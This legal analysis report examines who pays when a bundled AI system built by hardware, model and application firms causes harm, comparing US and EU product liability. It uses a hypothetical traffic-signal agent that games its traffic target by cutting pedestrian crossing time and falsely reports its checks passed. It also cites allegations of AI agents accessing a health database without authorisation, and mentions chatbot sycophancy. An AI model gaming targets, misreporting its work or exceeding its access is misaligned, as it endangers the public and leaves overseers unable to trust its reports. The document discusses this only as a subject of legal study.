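# Who is liable when a bundled AI system causes harm: hardware suppliers, model developers and application companies

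## What a bundled AI system is and who delivers it

A bundled AI system is one that a customer buys as a single package, although its hardware, model and application come from different firms. For example, a city that wants software to run its traffic lights may sign one contract for a system in which one firm supplies the chips and servers, another trained the AI model, and a third built the application that the city's engineers use. If the system injures somebody, the law has to determine which of these firms must pay the injured person, and then how the firms divide the cost among themselves.

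Liability also affects prevention, because a firm has more reason to spend money on preventing a certain kind of failure if it expects to pay for it than if it expects somebody else to. With AI models, some of that money would go on alignment, which means making a model act as its developers and users intend, even when no one is checking.

### What each firm controls and what it knows

Each technical part of the bundle is a layer. The hardware supplier provides the bottom layer, which may be chips, servers or cloud computing. It controls how the machines are made and tested, and how they are maintained if it runs the data centre. It knows roughly how often its chips fail, but usually knows little about what a particular customer's model is doing on them. The same type of chip may run a model that recommends films or one that controls traffic at a junction.

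The model developer trained the model, chose the training data and the behaviour that training rewarded, tested the model before release, and told buyers in its documentation what the model is fit for. How much control it keeps after the sale depends on how it delivers the model. It can correct or withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers and lets other firms reach over the internet, but it mostly can't do so once it has handed over the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

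The application company builds on the model to make the product that the customer uses. It decides what instructions the model gets, what equipment the model can operate and what checks stand between the model and that equipment. It is often also the integrator, the firm that combines the layers into the finished system. The customer that uses the system, such as a city or a hospital, is the deployer.

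Knowledge is spread unevenly along this chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes model developers as knowing the limits and known failure modes of their models but not how buyers will use them. Application companies are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they adapt the model for the settings where the harm happens. The customer understands its own use best but may never hear of failures found further up the chain. Sometimes firms keep what they know secret for commercial reasons. In other cases the firm that created a risk does not know it did so, or the risk comes from how two firms' technologies interact and cannot be seen until the system is running.

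Reed and colleagues conclude that putting the whole burden on one firm would make it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They would keep the regulated user as the main responsible party but also consider the firms behind it. The paper discloses that Microsoft, which sells cloud computing and AI products, funded the research. The description of what each firm knows seems hard to dispute, regardless of the funding. The conclusion is more open to argument, at least beyond the paper's subject, the regulation of businesses such as banks and online platforms. A compensation law might make one firm pay precisely because it is well placed to find out what the others know, or to collect from them afterwards.

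### The American export programme

Governments have started to promote these bundles by name. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which told the US Department of Commerce to support the export of "full-stack" AI packages by groups of companies, called consortia whatever their legal form. Commerce first asked the public for advice through a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, and received 238 comments. In April 2026 the International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that runs the programme, formally invited proposals in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that offers a complete package before it has a buyer.

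A package has to cover five layers, which the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page describes roughly as follows:

1. AI-optimised hardware, meaning data centres, cooling, chips, servers, storage and networking.
2. Data pipelines and labelling systems, the tools for collecting, cleaning and preparing data.
3. The AI models themselves, large or specialised.
4. Security measures that support the integrity of the models, the data and the infrastructure.
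5. Applications, the final products that apply AI to some real-world function.

For questions of liability, these can be grouped fairly well into hardware, model and application layers. Most data work goes into building the model or supplying its inputs. Security is harder to place because it can be part of any layer and a separate firm may provide it.

According to the International Trade Administration, a consortium can have any number of members and needs no particular legal structure, which leaves open whether a court would treat it as a joint venture. One firm can cover several layers and belong to several consortia. The firm that provides the largest share of each layer by value must be a member. Each consortium names an "anchor member", an American company with international experience that leads the group, submits the proposal and acts as the single point of contact for the programme.

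The consortia had submitted 78 applications by early July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). On 16 November Commerce named the first 33 designated packages. Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* that US commercial diplomats will offer them to foreign buyers from a "menu", with faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase, with applications due to open on 30 November, lets companies apply for a single deal without offering the full stack. The programme is now called the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". The change had appeared on the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) page by early October, but the older documents still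 use "AI" throughout.

According to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026), nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, so some must lead more than one. The nineteen include Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, and Snowflake, a data company. The company a foreign buyer associates with the system may therefore have made neither the chips nor the model.

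Salesforce's package shows that the layers don't always divide neatly between companies. Stan describes it as running on Salesforce's own cloud architecture, with Informatica handling data governance and AI agents using models from Salesforce and other companies. Two customers of the same package could therefore be using models from different developers, or one customer could be using models from several.

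The firm that owns the model must normally be at least 51 percent American-owned and controlled. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the International Trade Administration instead accepts a qualifying American firm that handles integration, fine-tuning (further training for a particular use), security and support. The member that supports the model in the bundle may therefore be a different firm from the one that trained it.

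### Liability in the programme documents

The call for proposals comes closest to addressing responsibility in its section on the business model. Each proposal must set out in broad terms which firms will "build, own, operate, deliver, and support" what the consortium sells. This is wider than the executive order, which covered only building, owning and operating data centres and related infrastructure. But the call does not require proposals to set out which firms will pay if something goes wrong.

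The other programme documents on how consortia organise themselves don't address liability for harm either. The 2025 Federal Register notice contained 28 questions for the public, covering how members should govern a consortium, whether each consortium should have a lead entity, and what paperwork would show who owns and operates the infrastructure. None concerned liability for harm. In its *FAQs*, the Department of Commerce says it expects agreements about members' participation to be in place and encourages anchor members to describe them in the proposal. Those agreements may well divide liability among the members, but the programme doesn't require them to. The anchor member's listed duties are organisational, and nothing in the call makes it responsible for another member's work.

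As a trade-promotion document, the notice unsurprisingly contains no rules on accidents, so ordinary law applies. The International Trade Administration states that forming or joining a consortium does not exempt anyone from other applicable laws. Because the buyers are abroad, those laws will often be foreign.

Under the call, a consortium's proposal need not name subcontractors or "local implementation partners", the firms in the buyer's country that install, integrate and maintain the system, unless their names are needed to calculate the American share of the hardware. The proposal might therefore not mention a local partner whose integration mistake caused an accident. The call is not entirely consistent on this point, since another passage asks for the next two largest providers in the hardware, data and application layers.

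### Negligence, strict liability and recourse

An injured person usually has two ways to bring a claim against a firm with which they have no contract. The first is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person must show that the firm owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonably careful firm would have, and that this caused the injury. The result depends heavily on what the firm could have foreseen, and this is where the scattered knowledge in an AI supply chain causes the most difficulty. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who has argued that many AI errors, perhaps most, are not foreseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. If he is right, a firm can often answer a negligence claim by truthfully saying that nobody could have foreseen the failure.

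Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. For products, they must still show that the product had a defect, which each legal system defines in its own way, and that the defect caused the harm. A chipmaker that tested every chip by the best available method and still shipped a bad one has a good defence to a negligence claim but may have none to a strict liability claim. It can be difficult to say what counts as a defect in software that learns its behaviour from data.

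Both routes concern the injured person's claim against the firms. A firm that pays such a claim may then have a separate claim, called recourse, against another firm. Suppose an application company pays an injured cyclist €1 million and then recovers €700,000 from the model developer. The cyclist keeps the full €1 million, but the model developer now bears most of the loss. Recourse may rest on a statute, on general legal principles, or on an indemnity, which is a contractual promise to bear another firm's liability.

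An indemnity generally binds only the firms that signed it. A consortium can agree that the application company will bear every loss, but the cyclist can still sue the hardware supplier if the law allows it. Where liability is joint and several, meaning that each liable firm can be made to pay the whole loss, the cyclist can collect everything from one firm and leave it to recover the other firms' shares. A firm's incentive to invest in alignment depends on how much of the loss it finally bears, which depends at least as much on this recourse between firms as on the cyclist's initial claim.

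### The traffic-signal case

This report uses an invented case to compare legal rules on the same facts. A city buys a signal-control agent, an AI system that sets the traffic lights itself rather than just advising an engineer. A hardware supplier, a model developer and an application company deliver the system, and the application company also acts as the integrator. The city is the deployer. A crash at one of the junctions injures several bystanders and causes a loss of €12 million. The bystanders have no contract with any of the firms, so they can't rely on any promise in the city's contract. The case has four variants, each with a different cause of the crash.

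In the first variant, a faulty chip makes arithmetic errors that corrupt the signal timings. The machine raises no alarm and keeps using the wrong numbers. The model and the application work as designed. Only the hardware supplier controlled how the chip was made, but a separate check on the timings higher up in the system might have caught the error.

In variant 2, the model is misaligned. The agent has a target for traffic flow, and the model meets it by cutting pedestrian phases, the periods when people on foot have a green light. It also falsely reports that its checks passed. Alignment failed in two ways, because the model met the target at the expense of what the city wanted, and its false report removed the warning that would have let the application company or the city step in. The model developer had the most influence over both failures, through training and testing. But it may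 not have known that anyone would give its model a traffic target, and whoever set that target without mentioning pedestrians should also have to explain that omission.

In **Variant 3 (the missing check)**, the model developer's documents require a separate safety check on the model's output, but the application company leaves it out. Here the developer did pass on the necessary knowledge, and the application company failed to act on it. Of the four variants, this is the easiest to describe as ordinary carelessness.

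**Variant 4: the untested combination.** The model is too large for the chips, so a compressed version goes into service, for instance with its weights stored at lower precision. In doubtful situations, the compressed model holds traffic back less often than the original did. Each part meets its own specification, but no one tested the combination. The hardware supplier can show that its chips work, the model developer that the model it trained tested well, and the application company that its software meets its specification. The integrator seems the natural party to have tested the combination. But it is much less clear than in the case of the bad chip whether the law required the integrator to do so, and whether the other two could leave the testing to it.

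## When a chip, a model or an application counts as a defective product

The bystanders in the traffic-signal case can use strict liability only if some part of the system was a defective product. American and EU law define "product" and "defect" differently. They differ most on a misaligned model, because most American courts would ask how somebody could have made it safer, while EU courts may not need to.

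### Defects in American law

American product liability is mostly state law that courts developed case by case, so the definitions vary. A common starting point is the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, published in 1998. It binds no court. Section 2 describes three kinds of defect:

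- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care.
- It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without that alternative.
- It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

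The classic manufacturing defect is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, lists the reasons courts gave for strict liability in such cases: the maker is better placed to test the product, it can spread the cost through insurance or prices, and an injured person would struggle to prove what went wrong on the assembly line. These reasons applied less well to later claims over products built exactly as designed. Courts moved towards weighing costs against benefits in those claims, so strict liability for a defective design is often closer to negligence than its name suggests.

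Under this risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, which often depends on whether a safer version was worth its cost. Juries seldom have precise figures, but suppose a fixed minimum green time for pedestrians would cost €200,000 over the life of the city's system, including engineering and slower traffic, and would cut the chance of a €12 million crash from 5 percent to 1 percent. The minimum would reduce the expected loss by 4 percent of €12 million, or €480,000, which is more than it would cost, so a design without it fails the test.

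The older consumer-expectation test treats a product as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Third Restatement largely drops this test for design defects and requires the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design. According to Sharkey, courts have not widely adopted that demanding requirement, although most use some form of risk-utility test.

In California, where many of the AI cases are pending, an injured person can use either test. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limited the consumer-expectation test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Someone crossing on a green light surely has such an expectation, but almost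 nobody has one about how far an engineer can safely compress an AI model.

### Products and defects under the EU Directive

The EU replaced its 1985 rules with Product Liability Directive 2024/2853, which applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. The Directive's explanatory recitals give AI systems as an example and treat software as a product whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud. Information as such is not a product, and neither is bare source code. The Directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

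A component can be physical or digital. It can also be a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. One example in the recitals is a continuous feed of traffic data to a navigation system, which is similar to what a signal-control agent needs.

Services fall outside the Directive unless they are related services, but the line between cloud software and a service is unclear. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes looking at who uses the software: who chose it, who decides when it runs, who feeds it data and who checks the results. For example, a tax adviser who uses a calculator is providing a service, while a company that makes a self-driving car and sells it to a taxi fleet has supplied a product, even though the fleet provides its passengers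 with a service.

On this view, a city that buys a signal-control agent looks much like the taxi fleet, because it picks the software, supplies the data from its junctions and oversees the result. If the application company instead ran the city's lights from its own control room, the arrangement would look more like a service, though the model the company had bought could still be a product. The institute calls its criteria tentative, and the EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

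Article 7 contains one general definition of defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person can rightfully expect, or the safety that EU or national law requires. The expectation is that of the public at large, not of the particular victim or buyer. A court must take several circumstances into account, and three of them matter a good deal for AI:

- the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale;
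- the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with this one;
- the moment the product left the maker's control, if the maker kept control after putting it on the market.

A maker normally has a defence if the defect did not exist when the product went on the market. The European Law Institute explains that this defence fails where the product became dangerous because its maker had designed it to keep learning. The defence also fails where the defect came from software or updates within the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A model developer that runs the model on its own servers therefore remains responsible under the Directive after release. A developer that handed over the weights and no longer supplies updates has a much better argument that its control has ended.

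In American law, Section 10 of the Third Restatement supports a duty to warn after sale when the seller knows, or reasonably should know, of a substantial risk. This is weaker than a duty to repair the model, but a warning might well be enough to make a city switch the agent off.

### American rulings on AI software

A chip is plainly a product under American law. Software is harder to classify, because section 19 of the Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property and includes other things only when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* notes that courts have traditionally hesitated to apply strict liability to software.

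In the leading ruling on generative AI, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that it did so because the complaint traced the harm to alleged design defects. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, groups the ruling with the social media addiction cases, in which courts looked at how particular features work instead of asking whether software in general is a product.

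Rulings at this stage settle little about whether an application is a product. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, Judge McLaughlin (2023) tentatively allowed a strict liability claim over the Uber app to proceed because the court had to accept as true the allegation that the app was a product. The judge left the evidence for later and noted that a written trial court ruling sets no precedent. In *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, a federal judge in California refused in April 2026 to halt a suit that includes a strict liability claim. But according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), that decision concerned parallel proceedings in state court, so it gives little guidance on product status.

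The largest test is in San Francisco, where a state court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI in February 2026 (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). Four more private suits followed in October, along with eight by state attorneys general. The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). On 1 December the families suing were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the developer responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*).

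In late 2026, a plaintiff who ties the harm to a specific design choice has a decent chance of getting past the opening stage of a lawsuit, but the underlying question of whether product liability applies remains open. *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (Mealey's, 2026) describes a motion in which Google argues that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable target for product liability.

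Most of this litigation concerns consumer chatbots. A traffic system is probably easier to classify as a product, because it produces signal timings rather than advice or conversation, and the city buys it as equipment for its junctions. Google's argument about changing outputs could still come up, since the agent also produces new timings all day. The model is the layer most open to dispute, particularly if the application company only accesses it over the internet.

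Sharkey would stop asking whether a technology is tangible, or whether it is a product or a service, and would allow claims where it exposes society to grave and widespread harm. That approach would easily cover a city's traffic lights, but it gives judges little guidance in smaller cases. Legislatures could also decide what counts as a product. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would classify chatbots as products and make providers liable even if they took all reasonable care. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reported in November that the bill was still in committee. As described, the bill wouldn't help the bystanders, because its duty concerns injury to a chatbot's user.

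### Which losses count

Under the Directive, the maker of a defective product is liable only for certain losses. Only natural persons can claim, which excludes the city and any company. Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Claimants can also recover financial losses that result from these harms, such as an injured bystander's lost wages.

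The Directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, meaning money lost without injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. If the crash closes the junction for a week, a shopkeeper on the corner can't use the Directive to recover lost sales.

American tort law makes a similar distinction. Section 21 of the Third Restatement covers economic loss that results from harm to a person or to the claimant's property other than the defective product itself. When a product damages only itself, the buyer usually has to rely on its contract, as the US Supreme Court held for maritime cases in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). American law does not exclude business property as such, so a courier company could claim for a van that the crash destroyed, which it could not do under the Directive.

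These limits leave out much of the harm that misaligned AI might do. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which several organisations brought against the large AI developers, alleges that AI agents acting without human control gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If this is true, the agents misbehaved seriously, but perhaps without injuring anyone or damaging any property. The Directive protects private data against destruction and corruption, but does not cover copying, disclosure or unauthorised access. The organisations are suing under California's unfair competition law for an injunction instead of damages.

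### Misaligned behaviour as a defect

In variant 2, the model cut the pedestrian phases to meet its traffic target and falsely reported that its checks had passed. The bystanders would probably like to call this a manufacturing defect, because then they wouldn't have to prove an alternative design. The developer presumably intended the model to report its checks truthfully, and it didn't. But a manufacturing defect normally distinguishes a bad unit from good ones made to the same plan, and every copy of this model has the same weights. A court would have to treat the developer's description of how the model should behave as the blueprint. That isn't absurd, but such descriptions are more like goals than engineering drawings.

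A failure-to-warn claim is more promising if the developer knew that its model sometimes games targets or misreports its work and told nobody. If warned, the application company could have measured the pedestrian phases independently. But the claim covers only the failure to warn, so a developer could avoid it by adding a paragraph to its documentation, without changing the model.

That leaves design defects, which fit best and which the pending chatbot suits already allege. Among other things, the plaintiffs in San Francisco complain of what the National Law Review calls ChatGPT's "sycophantic design". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Training can produce this form of misalignment, so these suits will partly test whether misaligned behaviour can be a design defect. The family in *Raine v. OpenAI* relies on consumer expectations, according to *AI Companies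 Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), so it might not need to show an alternative design.

Where the bystanders do need an alternative design, they could look for it in the model or in the application. In the model, it might be a different training reward, one that gives no credit for a check without evidence that the model ran it. Proving that this would have worked is expensive, since somebody may have to train a model that way and test it. It would be cheaper to run a rival developer's model, or an earlier version of the same model, in a simulation of the junction. If the other model keeps the pedestrian phases and moves traffic about as well, the bystanders have a fairly good comparison.

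The alternative design is much simpler at the application layer. The application company could have set a minimum pedestrian phase that the agent cannot change, and used separate software to record the checks. An ordinary traffic engineer can explain both to a jury. There is no comparable alternative at the hardware layer, where the chips only did the arithmetic the model required.

This creates a problem for anyone who wants liability to encourage alignment, because the easiest alternative to prove is a change to the application, even though the model misbehaved. Section 2 strengthens the effect because it refers to alternatives that the seller or a firm before it in the chain of distribution could have adopted. Either a safer model or a safer application therefore counts in a claim against the application company. But in a claim against the model developer, a check that a later firm could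 have added seems not to count, so the bystanders would have to show that the developer itself could have supplied something safer.

The developer's best defence is that, because no known training method reliably removes such behaviour, there was no alternative design to adopt and the model was not defective. If courts accepted this argument, developers would be least likely to pay damages for the failures that are least understood.

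But section 2 requires only that the alternative would have reduced the risk, so a training method that makes false reports rarer can qualify even if it doesn't eliminate them. The bystanders still have to show that the method would probably have prevented this particular crash, which is harder. If it would have prevented 70 percent of such episodes, they can argue that it more likely than not would have prevented theirs. If it would have prevented only 40 percent, they may well lose under the ordinary rules of proof.

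They could also argue that the developer should not have sold the model for unsupervised control. The developer would reply that a supervised model, or a conventional timing program, is a different product, and courts tend to be wary of alternatives that replace the product. The strength of that reply depends on what the developer marketed the model for. Under California's version of the risk-utility test, the lack of a better method is only one factor, and the developer has to justify the risk.

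The objection carries less weight in Europe. The European Law Institute says Article 7 may not require a comparison with another way of building the software. It could be enough that the risk exists and that the public can reasonably expect it not to. A pedestrian can surely expect a signal system not to take away crossing time and conceal it. But the institute also cautions that software errors are largely unavoidable, so an accident alone does not prove a defect, and that the Court of Justice has not yet decided whether national courts may weigh costs and benefits under this test.

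A developer might then try the Directive's defence for defects that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover. That defence does not cover a known defect that nobody can fix, and a developer that says no method removes the behaviour has more or less admitted that people in its field knew about it. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, make a related point about American lawsuits, where AI companies' candid public warnings become evidence that they foresaw the danger. They expect company lawyers to press for less candour, which would be bad for safety research.

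### Faulty chips, missing checks and untested combinations

The chip in variant 1 is the easiest case. If it makes errors that other chips of its type don't, it has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its design. If every chip of the type makes the same error, the claim is about the design, and an American court would probably ask the claimant to show a better design. The Directive applies the same test to both cases, based on what the public can expect. The public can very likely expect a chip not to corrupt results without raising an alarm, though perhaps not if the whole industry treats the error rate as normal. The finished system may also be defective if a reasonable check on the timings would have caught the error.

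In variant 3, the model developer's documents describe a safer alternative, a separate check on the output, and bystanders can use them as evidence against the application. Because the finished system lacks that check, it has a design defect under the risk-utility test. It could also have a manufacturing defect if the application company's own plans included the check but the company left it out of the build.

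Whether the model was also defective is less certain. An American court might well find that the instructions were adequate and reached the firm that needed them. Under the Directive, instructions are part of the assessment, but according to its recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The bystanders could argue that a model that needs an outside check to be safe is defective if the developer could foresee that some buyers would skip that check. This claim seems weaker than the one against the system, because many safe components depend on correct installation.

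In Variant 4, no part is faulty on its own, but compression has made the model less cautious. The combination can still be defective because the system the city bought is itself a product. In American law, the likely claim is again a design defect, since the firms built the system as planned and the plan was unsafe. The fairly obvious alternatives are chips with more memory, less compression, or a rule that holds traffic whenever the model's confidence is low. Testing the combination would have revealed the need for one of these changes, but testing is not itself a design, so a claim that nobody tested it fits better under negligence.

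The Directive goes further because it has a rule on products that people can be expected to use together. The European Law Institute reads this rule as allowing a court to judge a product's safety within a package or network as well as on its own. The model could therefore be defective despite passing its own tests, if its developer could reasonably foresee that buyers would compress it to fit smaller chips and that it would then hold traffic back less often. The same reasoning could in principle apply to the chips, but a general-purpose chip that computes correctly gives the bystanders very little basis for claiming a defect. Meeting a specification is useful evidence in both legal systems but not a complete defence, because the specification may have left out the condition that caused the crash.

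## The American rule on suppliers of components

Under the component parts doctrine in American law, a firm that sells a sound part is usually not liable when another firm builds a dangerous product with it. In a bundled AI system, the hardware supplier and the model developer both sell parts, so each has an interest in arguing that its part was sound and that the application company combined the parts badly.

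Under Section 5 of the Third Restatement, an injured person can still hold a component supplier liable in two ways. The first is to show that the component itself was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The supplier is then liable even if it had no part in designing the finished product.

The other way works even if the component was sound, but the injured person has to prove all of the following:

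1. The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the product.
2. The integration of the component made the product defective.
3. That defect caused the harm.

For example, a chipmaker that helped design a server would not be liable for a fire in the server's power supply, because adding the chip did not cause that defect. The law firm Thompson Coe explains in *Component Suppliers* that "component" includes raw materials as well as manufactured parts.

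### Why courts protect suppliers of sound parts

The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), after finding that every court to face the question had accepted the doctrine. Davis, who worked at a microwave oven factory, was reaching into a metal press to remove scrap when a colleague restarted the line and the press crushed his hand. Komatsu had fitted the press with a light curtain, which stops the line when something interrupts its infrared beam. But another company, Orii, had designed the line's layout to the factory owner's specifications and placed a robot in the path of the beam, so the line could run only with the light curtain switched off.

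A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu. The appeals court then asked the Tennessee court to state the law, so the Tennessee judges never decided whether Komatsu was liable. They collected the reasons other courts had given for the doctrine, most of which concern knowledge and cost. Without the doctrine, a supplier would have to hire experts to examine machines it had no role in designing, and might need one for every customer's line of business. One court thought the expense and the lost innovation outweighed the benefit of giving injured people another firm to collect from. Another reason was fairness, since the firm that designed the finished product is already responsible for it.

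A supplier is not liable merely because it knew about the buyer's plans. In an older case that the Tennessee court discussed, a worker fell into an open pit around a furnace. The furnace maker was not liable, even though it knew how the employer meant to install the furnace, because the employer had designed the pit and the furnace itself worked properly.

These reasons fit a chipmaker very well but a model developer less well, because they assume that the buyer understands the part well enough to design around it, and not every application company does. But a developer with thousands of customers would have to learn about thousands of businesses to check every use of its model.

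### Warnings to buyers, and parts that others add

Two related defences apply when the injured person claims that a warning was missing. The first protects bulk suppliers, which sell material in quantity, such as a tank car of solvent, to a business that processes or repackages it. A bulk supplier has no practical way to label the final product, so it can generally meet its duty by warning the buyer. A similar defence covers sales to expert buyers. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court said that a supplier can meet its duty to warn users by adequately warning its buyer, or by selling to a buyer that it knows is aware or should be aware of the danger. In either case, the supplier must actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to pass the warning on. The supplier in *Webb*, which dealt in raw asbestos, failed to establish the defence. California's standard jury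 instruction on components, *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, also quotes *Webb* for the two routes in section 5.

A model developer could compare its documentation to the bulk supplier's warning. The comparison is reasonable for a developer that hands over the weights and has no further involvement, but weaker for one that runs the model on its own servers, because that developer may be able to see what the model is doing and refuse to serve a dangerous use. Under the comments to section 5, a supplier need not warn an expert buyer that a part is unsuited to the buyer's special purpose. The comments leave open the case where the buyer lacks expertise and the supplier knows both the danger and the buyer's ignorance of it, which describes some AI supply chains fairly well.

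Another group of cases concerns harm from parts that somebody else added. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the family of a naval officer who died of an asbestos-related cancer sued the makers of valves and pumps on his ship. The equipment originally contained asbestos parts, but the Navy had replaced them with other companies' parts by the time he served on the ship. The California Supreme Court held that a maker is not liable for harm caused by another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or the maker participated substantially in creating the harmful combination. Being able to foresee the replacement parts did not make the makers liable.

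In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court was somewhat less generous to makers. Deciding a similar naval case under maritime law, it held that a maker must warn about a part it did not supply if its product requires that part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to think users will realise this. Three justices dissented and would have left the duty to warn with the maker of the dangerous part. The decision does not bind state courts in a case about traffic lights, but they could adopt its reasoning. The first condition matters most for bundled AI, because an application that works only with one developer's model would meet it, while a model that can run on any of a dozen chips doesn't require a particular one.

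### The claim against Google in Garcia

The most prominent attempt to apply section 5 to an AI model is the chatbot case mentioned earlier, which treated an app as a product. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. The defendants were Character Technologies, which made the app, its two founders and Google.

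According to the complaint, the founders of Character Technologies developed a language model called LaMDA while working at Google, but Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 to start the company. Google began supplying the company with cloud computing in 2023, and in August 2024 it rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence to the company's model.

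Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app and that the complaint identified no Google part inside it. Garcia replied that Google was a component maker. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), allowed the claim to go ahead. Taking the complaint's allegations as true, the judge found that they covered each element of section 5:

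- **The component.** It would not have been enough that Character Technologies used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design and development.
- **Participation.** Google had provided cloud infrastructure and specialised chips, without which, the complaint said, the app "wouldn't be a product".
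- **The defect.** The model imitated human mannerisms, which allegedly made the app defective and led Setzer to read too much into what it wrote.

The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Google's researchers had warned about the dangers of such models, which made it plausible that Google knew. Google also provided its cloud services only to sophisticated customers and, according to the complaint, had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs.

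The reasoning on participation is the weakest part of the ruling. The app could not run without Google's chips, which shows that Character Technologies depended on Google. But a car can't run without steel either, and that doesn't mean the steelmaker designed the car. The judge contrasted an earlier case in which a manufacturer had designed car seats with the carmaker and still had not substantially participated in integrating them. It is hard to see why renting out computing power should count as more participation than helping to design the seats. The history between the two companies may explain the ruling better than Google's supply of chips does.

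Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* says the decision is a sign that the entire AI supply chain, including cloud and hardware providers, could end up in court. That is a fair forecast of who will be sued, but the ruling gives little support for holding an ordinary cloud provider liable.

The ruling will also stay untested. In July 2025 the court refused to certify it for appeal, according to the National Law Review. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this and several other families' suits, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). So no court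 decided whether Google had supplied a component, whether that component was defective, or whether Google had taken part in integrating it. The judge also declined to say, at that stage, whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. She treated the app as a product, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why injured people sue component suppliers. The company filed in October 2026, according to Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). It agreed to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million, which Siegler's *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (2026) compares with the $2.7 billion Google paid two years earlier. A coalition of states has filed a notice in the bankruptcy asking for protections for children and other consumers, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's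 *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (2026). Anyone with a new claim against the app may find that a supplier is the only defendant with much money.

### Whether a general-purpose model is like a bolt

A bolt maker has the strongest defense under section 5 because its product does one simple thing, and any danger in the finished machine almost always comes from how the buyer used it.

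There is a case for treating a general-purpose model the same way. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that nobody trains such a model for just one job. Another firm can fine-tune it without knowing how the original developer built it, and the developer may not know about the fine-tuning or its purpose. They conclude that regulators should concentrate on uses instead of models.

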